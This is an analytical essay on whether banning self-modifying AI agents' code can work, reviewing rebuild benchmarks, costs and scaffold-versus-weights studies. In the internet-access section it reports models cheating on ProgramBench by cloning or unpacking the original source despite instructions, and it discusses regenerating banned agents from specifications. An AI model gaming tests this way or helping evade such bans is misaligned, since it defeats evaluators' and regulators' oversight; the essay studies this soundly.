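How hard it is to rebuild a program depends largely on what a person starts with. Someone with the old source code can ask a coding model to rewrite it. Someone with only a working copy can run it and imitate what it does. After a thorough ban, a person might have neither and would have to rely on a written specification or a general idea of how such agents work. Programmers and researchers have tried each of these approaches, though mostly with programs that are not self-modifying agents.

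### Starting from the source code

A person who has a program's source code can already run it. They would rewrite it to get a program that does the same job with different text, which might escape a copyright claim or a narrowly written code ban.

On March 31, 2026, about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked. Copies spread on GitHub, and Anthropic responded with takedown notices. The notices initially affected about 8,100 repositories, but Anthropic then narrowed them to one repository and its 96 forks (copies made by other users). Within hours of the leak, a rewrite called claw-code had also appeared, made with Codex, OpenAI's rival agent.

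The early claw-code, written in a few hours, was probably a working agent of the same general design as the original, with much of the product missing. A coding model can write a working agent in that time, since the core of one can fit into a few hundred lines. But a few hours is very little time to reproduce half a million lines, let alone to check that the result behaves like the original.

Tests on other programs support this guess. In *Code Migration* (2026), a benchmark from the AI evaluation company Vals AI, a model is given a program's full source and must rewrite it in another programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the old one. At the end of October 2026, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed about 70 percent of the tests and took an average of three hours and 20 minutes per program. Only one model, Claude Fable 5, had completely reproduced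 any of the benchmark's modern command-line programs, and it succeeded in six of 120 attempts. So models usually got some of the behavior wrong even when they had the source.

Those scores may understate what the models can do. On a later version of the benchmark, which has revised tests and a different scaffold, Sonnet 5.5 passed about 87 percent, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. Because the tests and scaffold changed at the same time, it's unclear from these scores how much each contributed to the 17-point rise.

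A rewrite can go better when someone who knows the program directs it. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, released a version that Claude Code had written from scratch. chardet is a widely used Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Willison (2026) describes the process in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*. Blanchard listed the requirements and turned them into a design document with Claude's help. Claude then worked in an empty repository without the old source code, under instructions not to base anything on code with the old license. The plan began with the tests, followed by the code that had to pass them. Blanchard reviewed and tested every piece and had Claude revise it where necessary.

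Other programs can use the new chardet without any changes, and Blanchard says it is much faster and more accurate than the old one. But a plagiarism detector found at most 1.29 percent similarity between the new version and the previous release, compared with roughly 80 to 93 percent for other releases. A search for the old files would therefore miss the new version, even though it is a full functional equivalent.

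The rewrite started a dispute because Blanchard also changed the license. Mark Pilgrim, who created chardet in 2006, objected that the old license required modified versions to keep the same terms, and that this was not a "clean room" rewrite, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes the new code. Compaq copied the basic startup software of IBM's PC this way in 1982. Blanchard admitted that no such separation existed, but argued that the measured similarity showed the new code was independent. Richard Fontana, who coauthored the third version of the old license, saw no basis for requiring the new release to keep that license. Willison leans toward Fontana's view but finds both sides credible.

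Claude had very likely seen chardet's code during training, so starting from an empty repository doesn't guarantee that the new code is independent of the old. It also consulted one file from the old codebase while it worked. Such exposure counts against the rewrite in a copyright dispute, but it helps someone trying to get around a code ban. If a public agent's code was in the training data, deleting the code from GitHub won't remove what the model learned from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has been public since 2025, and recent models have probably seen both its paper and its code.

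### Starting from the program's behavior

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a coding model can rebuild a program by running it and watching what it does, without seeing its source code. It used 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg. The model received only each program's documentation and its executable, the form that a computer can run but a person can't easily read.

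The model could run the executable any number of times, but it couldn't go online or decompile the file. It could write its replacement in any programming language. Hidden tests, typically about 770 per program, then checked whether the replacement's output matched the original's.

The paper, published in May 2026, reports results for nine models, all using mini-SWE-agent as the scaffold. None passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs.

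This is a severe standard, because a replacement that handles hundreds of commands correctly but words one error message differently counts as a failure. Yang and colleagues point out that the model could have discovered any tested behavior by running the original, though it would have had to think of trying it. In 98 percent of runs, the models also submitted their work before using up the six hours or 1,000 steps they were allowed. Opus 4.7 cost an average of only $3.81 per program.

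By the time Snorkel AI, a data company, interviewed John Yang shortly after the release, one of OpenAI's GPT models had become the first to score above zero. In November, Vals AI tested the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and ranked it first of 66 models at 19.00 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 second at 18.50 percent. These figures are presumably the shares of programs that the models rebuilt completely, since that is the benchmark's main measure and the scores correspond exactly to 38 and 37 of the 200 programs. If so, the best models went from rebuilding none of the programs to rebuilding almost a fifth of them in about six months.

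Some of the scores between May and November need careful interpretation. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's safeguards diverted some of the testers' requests from Fable 5 to a lesser model, including 100 percent of those on ProgramBench. The safeguards may have misclassified the work as an attack, since rebuilding a program from its executable resembles reverse engineering. Asking a hosted model to write an agent from a published paper would be less likely to trigger them.

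#### More money and more feedback

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, suggests that a model can do much better if it has more time and can see some of the tests. The task is also to rebuild programs from their behavior and documentation, but the model can see about two-thirds of the tests on average and run them as it works. The rest stay hidden so that it can't just memorize the answers. The budget is also far larger, with one run lasting 19 days and costing $2,600.

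Under these conditions, Opus 4.7, which completed nothing on ProgramBench, rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best replacements passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives Opus 4.7's overall score as 56 percent, the highest at the time.

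The two benchmarks use different programs, so the gap between 0 and 56 percent can't all come from the budget and the visible tests. But the gap suggests that ProgramBench's scores are low partly because the models did little work and had little information. Someone determined to rebuild an agent would spend more than $3.81 and would probably write some tests first.

The models could also have remembered the original code instead of working it out. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the successes. Yang and colleagues made the models write in a different programming language from the original's. If the models had mainly been reciting, all their scores should have fallen. The two Claude Opus models got noticeably worse, but the three GPT models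 improved and the rest hardly changed.

#### How size matters

Large programs are much harder to rebuild. On ProgramBench, every model tended to do better on simple utilities such as fzf, a search tool, and gron, which makes JSON data easier to search. In May, no model could rebuild FFmpeg (roughly 486,000 lines), the PHP interpreter (roughly 278,000 lines) or the typesetting program Typst (about 56,000 lines). Largely the same programs were hard for all the models, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the programs themselves. The Decoder reports a similar limit on MirrorCode, where every model failed on the most complex programs.

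Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree at a little over 1,100 lines of the original per hour. At that rate, rebuilding Claude Code's 512,000 lines would take almost 19 days. People with the source could work faster and run many agents at once, but it still seems very unlikely that claw-code was a complete rewrite made within hours.

The Darwin Gödel Machine and similar research agents are at the easier end of the range because they have a few thousand lines of code, well below ProgramBench's median of 8,635. The replacement may be shorter still. Among the rebuilt programs that passed at least three-quarters of their tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of that difference may be due to missing features, but these programs kept most of the original behavior. The models also put nearly all the code into a few long files, which makes it less pleasant to maintain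 but matters little to someone who only wants to run it.

#### What happens with an internet connection

Both benchmarks cut the models off from the internet, which someone rebuilding a program in practice would not do. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to look up the source code. A panel of other models judged that three of the four cheated on 20 to 36 percent of the programs, usually by finding the source. Some cloned the original repository. Others installed the program through a package manager, a tool that downloads software, and read the files it had saved. The judges often disagreed about what counted as cheating, so the exact rates are uncertain.

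This behavior spoils a benchmark, but it would help someone whose favorite agent had disappeared from GitHub. A coding model asked to replace the agent might first look for a surviving copy, and if it found one, it wouldn't need to rebuild the agent.

### Starting from a description

If officials really did remove every copy, nobody could run the original or look up its source, and a rebuilder would depend on a description. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tested this on the right kind of program, a coding agent. The experiment had three steps:

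1. A language model wrote a specification for a coding agent. In 926 words, it covers how to start the agent and give it a task, how the agent should handle tools, errors and long conversations, and the loop in which it calls a tool and reads the result.
2. Claude Code, using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the specification and a one-line instruction to implement it in a single Python file. The program it wrote worked without any manual changes.
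3. The new agent received the same specification and the same instruction. It wrote a second agent, which also met the specification.

Monperrus, a professor of software technology in Stockholm, compares this to the milestone of a compiler compiling itself. A compiler translates source code into something a computer can run. The first compiler for a new language has to be written in another language, but once it works, it can compile a version of itself written in the new language. Similarly, Claude Code was needed only to build the first agent. After that, the specification, the new agent, and access to a model were enough. Monperrus concludes that the specification is the thing to preserve and improve, and that the code is in principle disposable.

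This is the most direct support so far for the premise that a coding model can easily regenerate an agent. If a 926-word specification is enough, a rebuilder could keep it in an email or ask a model to write it again. But Monperrus checked both agents against the specification by hand, and the experiment didn't measure how well either one solves programming problems. *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a shorter account, calls the second agent "observationally equivalent" to the first because both meet the specification. That is a weak kind of equivalence. The first and best agents of the Darwin Gödel Machine could both meet a specification for a program that takes a task, uses tools and edits code, but the best one solved more than twice as many problems.

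Monperrus's advice for writing specifications makes this problem worse. The advice is to describe what the program does and leave out how it does it, so that the description stays valid as models change. This is sensible for an ordinary program, but much of an agent's performance can depend on how it works. A short specification might not mention that the agent should write up to three candidate repairs and choose among them, and a coding model that follows the specification could leave that out. Adding each such technique would take only a sentence or two, but the person rebuilding the agent would have to know about it.

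Monperrus names two other limits. First, the specification is simple, and it is an open question whether the method works for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. Second, the method works only with recent, leading models, because earlier or smaller ones wrote programs that failed to run or did the wrong thing. The best model in the experiment is now several releases old, so the second limit is less restrictive than it was in March.

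The software company StrongDM has gone further with a project called Attractor. Its specification is about 34,900 words long, roughly 38 times the length of Monperrus's, and its repository contains no program code. Anyone who wants the program asks a coding agent to build it from the text. Monperrus takes Attractor as evidence that longer specifications remain workable, but warns that they are harder to check, since the tests must cover more behavior and parts of the text may contradict each other. Attractor also shows that people can already publish software without including any code that a ban could remove.

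Monperrus also cites a much larger case: three to seven OpenAI engineers used Codex to produce a codebase of about a million lines without writing any by hand. They treat its documentation as the authoritative version. But the work took five months, so it is better evidence that AI can write a large program under close direction than that anyone could regenerate one overnight.

#### Starting from a general idea

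A language model wrote the 926-word specification, so Monperrus's experiment started from little more than the idea of a coding agent. That was enough to produce a coding agent, just as GPT-4 could write a simple agent from a non-programmer's idea in 2023. But thousands of different programs fit the idea of a coding agent, so the idea alone could not have produced a particular one.

A general idea can also leave out an important detail. Suppose someone remembers that the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code and tests the result, but forgets the archive. A coding model might well suggest one, particularly if its training data included the original paper. Without an archive, the rebuilt agent would probably run without errors but hardly improve, as happened when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive.

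### What a 3,000-line rebuild would cost

Developers of hosted models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A rough estimate for a program of 3,000 lines, which is about the size of a research agent with its outer loop, could go like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the program | 3,000 lines × 10 tokens per line | 30,000 tokens |
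| Writing it out once | 30,000 tokens × $40 per million | $1.20 |
| Allowance for retries and testing | $1.20 × 40 | $48 |

Ten tokens per line is an assumption, and dense code would need more. The price is Anthropic's rate for text that Claude Fable 5.2 produces, as listed by Vals AI. Text that the model reads costs $8 per million tokens.

The multiplier matters most because a model always takes more than one attempt to write a program of this size. It reads the specification, writes some code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. At every step, the scaffold also sends it the record so far, and the model's developer charges for that too. On Vals AI's code migration test, GPT-6 Astra averaged 19 million tokens per program, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 352 million.

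The figure of 40 comes from gotree. Under the same assumptions, writing out its 16,000 lines once would cost $6.40, and the actual bill was $251, about 39 times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide, because an older model with different prices did the work and had to match gotree's output exactly, which a person rebuilding an agent wouldn't require.

The result is consistent with other evidence. The five most accurate models on the code migration test cost between $6.51 and $112.97 per program, and $48 is near the middle of that range. On ProgramBench, average bills in May ranged from three cents to about $27, and the work was usually incomplete. A 3,000-line rebuild would therefore probably cost tens of dollars, or somewhat more than a hundred if it went badly. The rebuilder's time could easily be worth more than that, especially if they reviewed every piece as Blanchard did.

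Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of ten, the rebuild would cost $480, about a fiftieth of the $22,000 that Zhang and colleagues spent on one run of the search that found the improvements. Someone who already has a description of those improvements can therefore get them for a small part of their original cost.

### Matching the original agent's performance

In one respect, an agent is easier to rebuild than the programs in these benchmarks. A replacement for a data tool has to reproduce the original's output exactly, but a replacement for an agent only has to solve about as many problems, because the agent's own output varies between runs with the model's replies. The models' failure to rebuild most of ProgramBench's programs perfectly is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't write an agent that works well.

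But it is harder to find out whether an agent is good. When a model rebuilds a data tool, it can run the original, compare the outputs and see a mistake at once. An agent can run without errors, meet its specification and still be mediocre, and that becomes visible only over many tasks. Suppose the original solved half of 200 tasks. A replacement with exactly the same ability would score within about seven percentage points of 50 percent on most attempts, because the standard error is

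√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

Someone whose rebuilt agent scored 46 percent couldn't tell whether it was slightly worse than the original or had scored lower by chance. Testing on more tasks would help, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many.

This testing can cost more than writing the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 cycles cost $22,000, or about $275 each, and much of that was presumably spent running agents on test problems. Carefully comparing one replacement with the original might therefore cost several times as much as the $48 rebuild. A person who just wanted a useful agent could skip the comparison and try the replacement in ordinary work.

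None of these experiments gave a coding model the published description of a self-modifying agent, withheld the code, and compared the rebuilt agent's scores with the original's. That test would settle whether a model can rebuild such an agent. Monperrus used the right kind of program but didn't measure its performance, while the benchmarks measured performance carefully but used other kinds of programs. There is still good reason to expect a rebuild of the Darwin Gödel Machine to succeed, because the paper gives the rule for choosing parents, pseudocode for the outer loop, and the six code changes behind the best agent.

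A self-modifying agent may also require less from whoever rebuilds it than an ordinary program does. The first version can be poor, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent was, if the outer loop works, a benchmark is available, and the rebuilder can pay for a new search.

If an agent's developers never published their improvements, its users might know that it solved far more problems than its rivals without knowing why. A coding model could quickly write them an agent with the same tools and commands, but it would have no description of the changes that made the original better. The users would have to guess those changes or pay for a new search, which might find different ones.

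## Whether capability lies in the weights or in the scaffold

If the third premise of the futility argument is right, a rebuilt agent should perform about as well as the original with the same model. The best available evidence comes from studies that compare the same models' scores in different scaffolds. If most competent scaffolds do about equally well with a given model, a rebuilt one probably will too.

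Some researchers find that the scaffold matters more than the model, while others find that changing the scaffold makes hardly any difference. Much of this disagreement comes from comparing different scores.

### Splitting the variation in scores

In a study of agents on medical tasks, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of a model m in a scaffold h on a run r as

y(m, h, r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, r)

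- μ is the average of all the scores.
- α(m) is the model part, the distance between μ and the model's average over all scaffolds.
- β(h) is the scaffold part, the distance between μ and the scaffold's average over all models.
- γ(m, h) is the interaction, which is whatever remains of the pair's average score after the first three terms. It is positive when a model and a scaffold suit each other unusually well.
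- ε(m, h, r) is noise, the difference between one run and the pair's average.

If every model runs in every scaffold equally often, the squares of the last four terms, summed over all scores, add up exactly to the total variation around μ, so each term has a definite share of it.

Suppose models A and B each run once in scaffolds X and Y, with these scores:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
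|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80 | 78 | 79 |
| **Model B** | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| **Average** | 65 | 59 | 62 |

Model A averages 17 points above 62, and model B 17 points below. Scaffold X averages 3 points above, and scaffold Y 3 below. From those figures alone, A should score 62 + 17 + 3 = 82 in X. It actually scores 80, so the interaction is −2, and in each of the other three cells it is also 2 points, up or down. The sums of squares are:

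- Model: 4 × 17² = 1,156
- Scaffold: 4 × 3² = 36
- Interaction: 4 × 2² = 16

The total is 1,208, of which the model accounts for about 96 percent.

If two models, C and D, are nearly equal, C might score 80 in scaffold X and 70 in scaffold Y, while D scores 78 and 69. The models' averages are then 0.75 points from the overall average, and the scaffolds' averages are 4.75 points from it. The sums of squares are 2.25 for the model, 90.25 for the scaffold and 0.25 for the interaction, so the scaffold accounts for about 97 percent of the total.

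The answer therefore depends on which models the researcher compares. Models may also contribute a lot to performance even when they explain only a small share of the differences in it. If three cyclists are equally fit, their bicycles will explain most of the differences between their times, even though each time still depends on the cyclist's fitness.

Within a single benchmark, either the model or the scaffold can account for most of the variation in scores, depending on which models are compared. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday jobs, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach and afford. The models' averages ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 percent, while the scaffolds' averages ranged only from 42.9 to 45.2 percent. For the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the formula attributes about 96 percent of the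 variation to the model. For the three leading models alone, it attributes about 2 percent to the model, 55 percent to the scaffold and 43 percent to the interaction between them.

Most of the variation among those three comes from one scaffold. The two OpenAI models scored between 62 and 66 percent in four of the scaffolds, but only 55.4 and 53.2 percent in Claude Code, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0 percent. Each of these figures is an average over 900 attempts, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

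### Evidence that the scaffold matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, from May 2026, makes the best-known case for scaffolds. It argues that the scaffold often matters at least as much as the model on long tasks and among comparable leading models, a claim it calls the Binding Constraint Thesis.

The theoretical argument for the scaffold's importance is that a model depends on it for everything it knows about the task in progress, including whether a command has failed. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't respond to an error the scaffold doesn't report. This is a good argument that a bad scaffold can severely limit a good model, but it doesn't show that competent scaffolds differ much from one another, since most of them report errors.

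The paper also describes a controlled experiment. The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds that they had designed for the purpose. The minimal scaffold sent the model the whole history of the task and did not retry after a failed tool call. The improved one summarized old steps, offered fewer tools and retried. The full one also checked the model's work after each step and could return to an earlier state when something went wrong. The average scores were:

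| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GLM-5.1** | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold for a given model moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved them by 2.5 to 5. In the paper, the average variance across scaffolds for a fixed model was 7.8 times the average variance across models for a fixed scaffold. By the formula above, the scaffold accounts for about 88 percent of the variation in these scores and the model for about 3 percent.

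Both design choices favor that result. The researchers picked three models that were almost tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores from 44.6 to 45.4, which made it almost certain that the model's share would be small. This is legitimate, since the thesis concerns comparable models, but it means that the 88 percent doesn't measure how much of an agent's ability comes from its weights. The minimal scaffold was also deliberately poor. Someone rebuilding a banned agent would more likely build something like the improved version, and moving from the improved to the full version added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Those gains are still worthwhile, particularly for GLM-5.1.

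The paper's other evidence comes from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9 to 55.4 percent, when it ran in Claude Code instead. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, two scaffolds gave OpenAI's o4-mini scores almost 48 points apart. Gaps that large show how much a poor match between model and scaffold can lower a score, but different teams built these scaffolds with different amounts of effort, and the leaderboards don't show which feature caused the gaps.

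### Evidence that it matters less

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether changing the scaffold changes scores more than rerunning the same scaffold does. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs. All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, those estimated to take a human more than an hour, and four also attempted nearly all the rest.

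Averaged over those four models on the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. With the same weights, mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines, performed about as well on these tasks as Claude Code, one of the largest scaffolds. This is probably the best evidence for the third premise.

The results for individual tasks are similar. On the hard set, changing the scaffold changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median, from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13 percent, while changing the model changed 26 percent. Scaffolds also didn't seem to have particular tasks that they reliably passed when others failed. With the two Qwen models, Liu and Han looked at tasks where, in each of two runs, one scaffold in a pair passed and the other failed. The same scaffold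 passed both times in five cases, and the scaffold that passed switched in seven.

One repeat run shows how easily noise can look like a scaffold effect. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other the first time. The second time, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. A researcher who had done only the second run might have reported that gap as real. Small task sets are even less reliable, since an experiment with 45 tasks will detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

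Some pairings did differ by more than chance would explain, and the same scaffold can be the worst choice for one model and the best for another. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set, probably because of a small difference in how they handled long replies. When a reply reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 tasks in OpenCode failed after replies were cut off this way. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard set, though the gap was less than 2 points on the larger set.

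Scaffolds differed more in cost than in performance. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. The owner of a self-modifying agent has to pay for thousands of attempts, so a replacement scaffold that solved just as many problems at three times the price would be a poor substitute.

Several other benchmarks show models differing more than scaffolds. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long professional tasks collected with more than 250 experts. The scores of twelve models in one scaffold spanned 16.8 points, while those of GPT-5.5 in five scaffolds spanned 4.9. The larger number of models explains little of this gap, because if scores are normally distributed, twelve will on average span only about 1.4 times as much as five. Claude Opus 4.7's scores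 spanned 7.2 points in three scaffolds. Liu and Han point out that most of these figures come from single runs, so part of the 4.9 and 7.2 points may be noise.

In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), which covers research work, scores varied by 15 points across models but only two or three across scaffolds. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organize scattered information, scores varied by 27.2 points across models, and no scaffold moved the average by more than 0.7. But *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business operations, shows a much larger effect of scaffolds. With the model fixed, the best and worst of five scaffolds were typically 8.6 points apart, and in one case 15.4.

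### Weak models and awkward pairings

One reason for these differences is that some models depend more on their scaffold than others. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a local machine, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. In general, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76).

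This is some evidence against the idea that better models will always need equally elaborate scaffolds. It also matters for someone who gets the code from a strong hosted model and runs it with a weaker open-weight one, because the weaker model may lose the most performance if the new scaffold doesn't suit it. But ten models are a small sample, and even the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sensitive to the scaffold on a stricter measure, with its share of tasks earning full marks varying by about 9 points.

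OpenCode was Qwen3.8-27B's best scaffold in this study and its worst in Liu and Han's. The tasks and settings differed, so both results may be right. It is therefore hard to call any scaffold good or bad for a model in general, and whoever rebuilds a scaffold could easily draw the wrong conclusion from one benchmark.

Leading models can also perform much worse in one scaffold than in another. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks. Claude solved 57 percent in the OpenHands scaffold but only 30 percent in Pi, while GPT solved 49 percent in OpenHands and 60 percent in Pi. Because the models' ranking reversed between scaffolds, a ranking based on either one alone would have been misleading.

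Based on the agents' logs, part of the reason seems to be that Pi's command tool had no default time limit, so if a command never finished, the model waited until time ran out. GPT-6 Astra set its own limit on more than half of its commands. In one case, Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two scaffolds by running an image editor command that never finished. In Pi, the run ended there. The other scaffold had a time limit, which takes about a line of code to add. It stopped the command after 300 seconds and notified the model, which found the mistake and finished the job.

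Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The example is still useful for judging regeneration, because a coding model might well leave out a detail like this, and the rebuilt agent would then do much worse with some models than with others. The rebuilder could fix it quickly after reading a few failed runs, if they knew to look.

### When the task depends on memory

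Scaffolds also matter more on some tasks than on others. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of medical task, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variation, the scaffold for 12, the interaction between the two for 12, and noise for 18. On tasks that required finding a fact in a patient's long history, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40 percent. The history was too long for the model to read at once, so the results depended heavily on how the scaffold managed it.

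The difference between scaffolds was often whether the agent finished at all. On two of the four kinds of task, Wang and colleagues compared how often agents gave an answer with how good the answers were. For a given model, answer quality usually differed by only 2 to 6 points on questions that every scaffold had answered, but the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also separate finishing from succeeding, and found that one scaffold can be better for finishing and another for succeeding. In such cases, the weights may contain the ability to answer correctly while the scaffold determines whether the agent gives an answer.

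An extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two setups, described in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, adapted to the model provider's own service, also preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

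GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup and 99.9 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapted run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup and 100 percent in the adapted one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

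The same weights therefore produced scores almost 30 points apart, and anyone who had seen only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model. But the adapted setup seems to have worked by letting the model keep what it had already worked out, not by supplying the skill to play the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two settings were again keeping the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations.

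This scaffold feature adds a great deal and would be easy to recreate under a code ban. Anyone who knows about the settings can turn them on if the provider offers them. With a hosted model, the provider may store the reasoning in a form that the customer can't read, so the provider could withdraw the feature, but banning an agent's code would not remove it.

### Why the shares differ so much

The table uses the same formula to split several of these sets of scores. It combines the interaction and noise because some researchers ran each pair only once or published only averages.

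| Tasks | Models compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday jobs | 11, from weak to strong | 96% | Under 1% | 4% |
| Everyday jobs | The three strongest | 2% | 55% | 43% |
| Medical tasks | Five open-weight models | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Work tasks | Eight of similar strength | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Software repairs | Three nearly equal | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The fourth row comes from Harness-Bench and leaves out its two weakest models. The other eight had averages between 65.8 and 70.7.

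As the models become more alike, their share falls, as in the two worked examples. The rest can go to either of the other columns. In the last row, almost all of it went to the scaffold because the researchers had built one scaffold to be worse than the others, and all three models did worst in it. With finished products, more of it went to the interaction and noise, so there is less reason to think one scaffold is generally better and more reason to test each pairing of model and scaffold.

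The Binding Constraint Thesis would fail its own test if, among comparable models on long tasks, scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a balanced experiment, this depends only on whether the model or the scaffold accounts for more of the variation, because the interaction between them counts equally on both sides. By that standard, the results for the three strongest models on everyday jobs support the thesis. The results for the eight models on work tasks narrowly contradict it, with the model accounting for 31 percent of the variation and the scaffold for 28 percent. With single runs, that is effectively a tie, and it is debatable whether either set of tasks is long enough to count. The cautious form of the thesis, that scaffolds often matter as much as the choice among similar models, is probably true, but it concerns how to read leaderboards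 and doesn't settle where an agent's ability comes from.

### What "in the weights" could mean

People who say that capability lies in the weights may mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the weights are necessary. This is true, but some kind of scaffold is necessary too, so the claim gives no reason to expect a rebuilt scaffold to work as well as the old one.

A model's weights are not sufficient with every plain scaffold. Claude Opus 5 lost almost half its score when it moved from OpenHands to Pi, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points in ARC-AGI-3's standard setup. But there is good evidence that, in ordinary programming, a strong model usually does well in at least one short and simple scaffold. On the 45 hard tasks in Liu and Han's study, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 in mini-SWE-agent, 36 or 37 in Claude Code and 38 in OpenCode. The older Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task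 of its usual result when Liu and Han removed either Claude Code's editing tools or its command line.

The remaining claim is that the weights account for the larger share of an agent's performance. The table shows why this has no general answer. It is also the wrong question for the third premise, which keeps the model fixed. If the owner of model m replaces scaffold X with scaffold Y, the average change in score is

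[β(Y) + γ(m, Y)] − [β(X) + γ(m, X)]

The terms μ and α(m) have canceled out, so the model's share of the variation makes no difference. In the first worked example, the model accounted for 96 percent of the variation, yet model B lost 10 points when it moved from X to Y. In the second, the model accounted for about 2 percent, and model C also lost 10 points. Showing that models differ more than scaffolds therefore doesn't establish the third premise of the futility argument. That requires comparing the banned scaffold with its likely replacement, using the model that the owner actually uses.

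For a strong model doing ordinary programming, the difference between the original scaffold and a competently built replacement will probably be small, perhaps a few points. With a weaker model, or on tasks that depend heavily on memory, it could be 10 points or far more until somebody finds the fault in the replacement. There is less evidence about self-modifying agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over well to other models on one benchmark but barely on the other. All these studies measured how well an agent does its assigned tasks. Two scaffolds could score the same on those tasks and still differ in how well the agent improves its own code over many rounds, which is the ability a ban on self-modifying agents would be meant to stop.

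## The reply that the danger lies in techniques

A defender of a code ban can answer the futility argument by saying that the code matters less than the method it contains for finding improvements. On this view, a published agent is dangerous because it gives a good search method to people who would not have thought of it, and taking down the code slows the method's spread. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives this reply some support, since removing its archive eliminated 27 of the 30 points it had gained on SWE-bench.

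### What a technique is

A technique here is a general method for making or finding improvements that many different programs could use. One example is keeping every working agent and sometimes going back to an old one. Code implements a technique in one particular program. Two programs can use the same technique without sharing a line of code, and one program can use dozens of techniques.

A specification, which describes what one particular program must do, may include the technique or leave it out.

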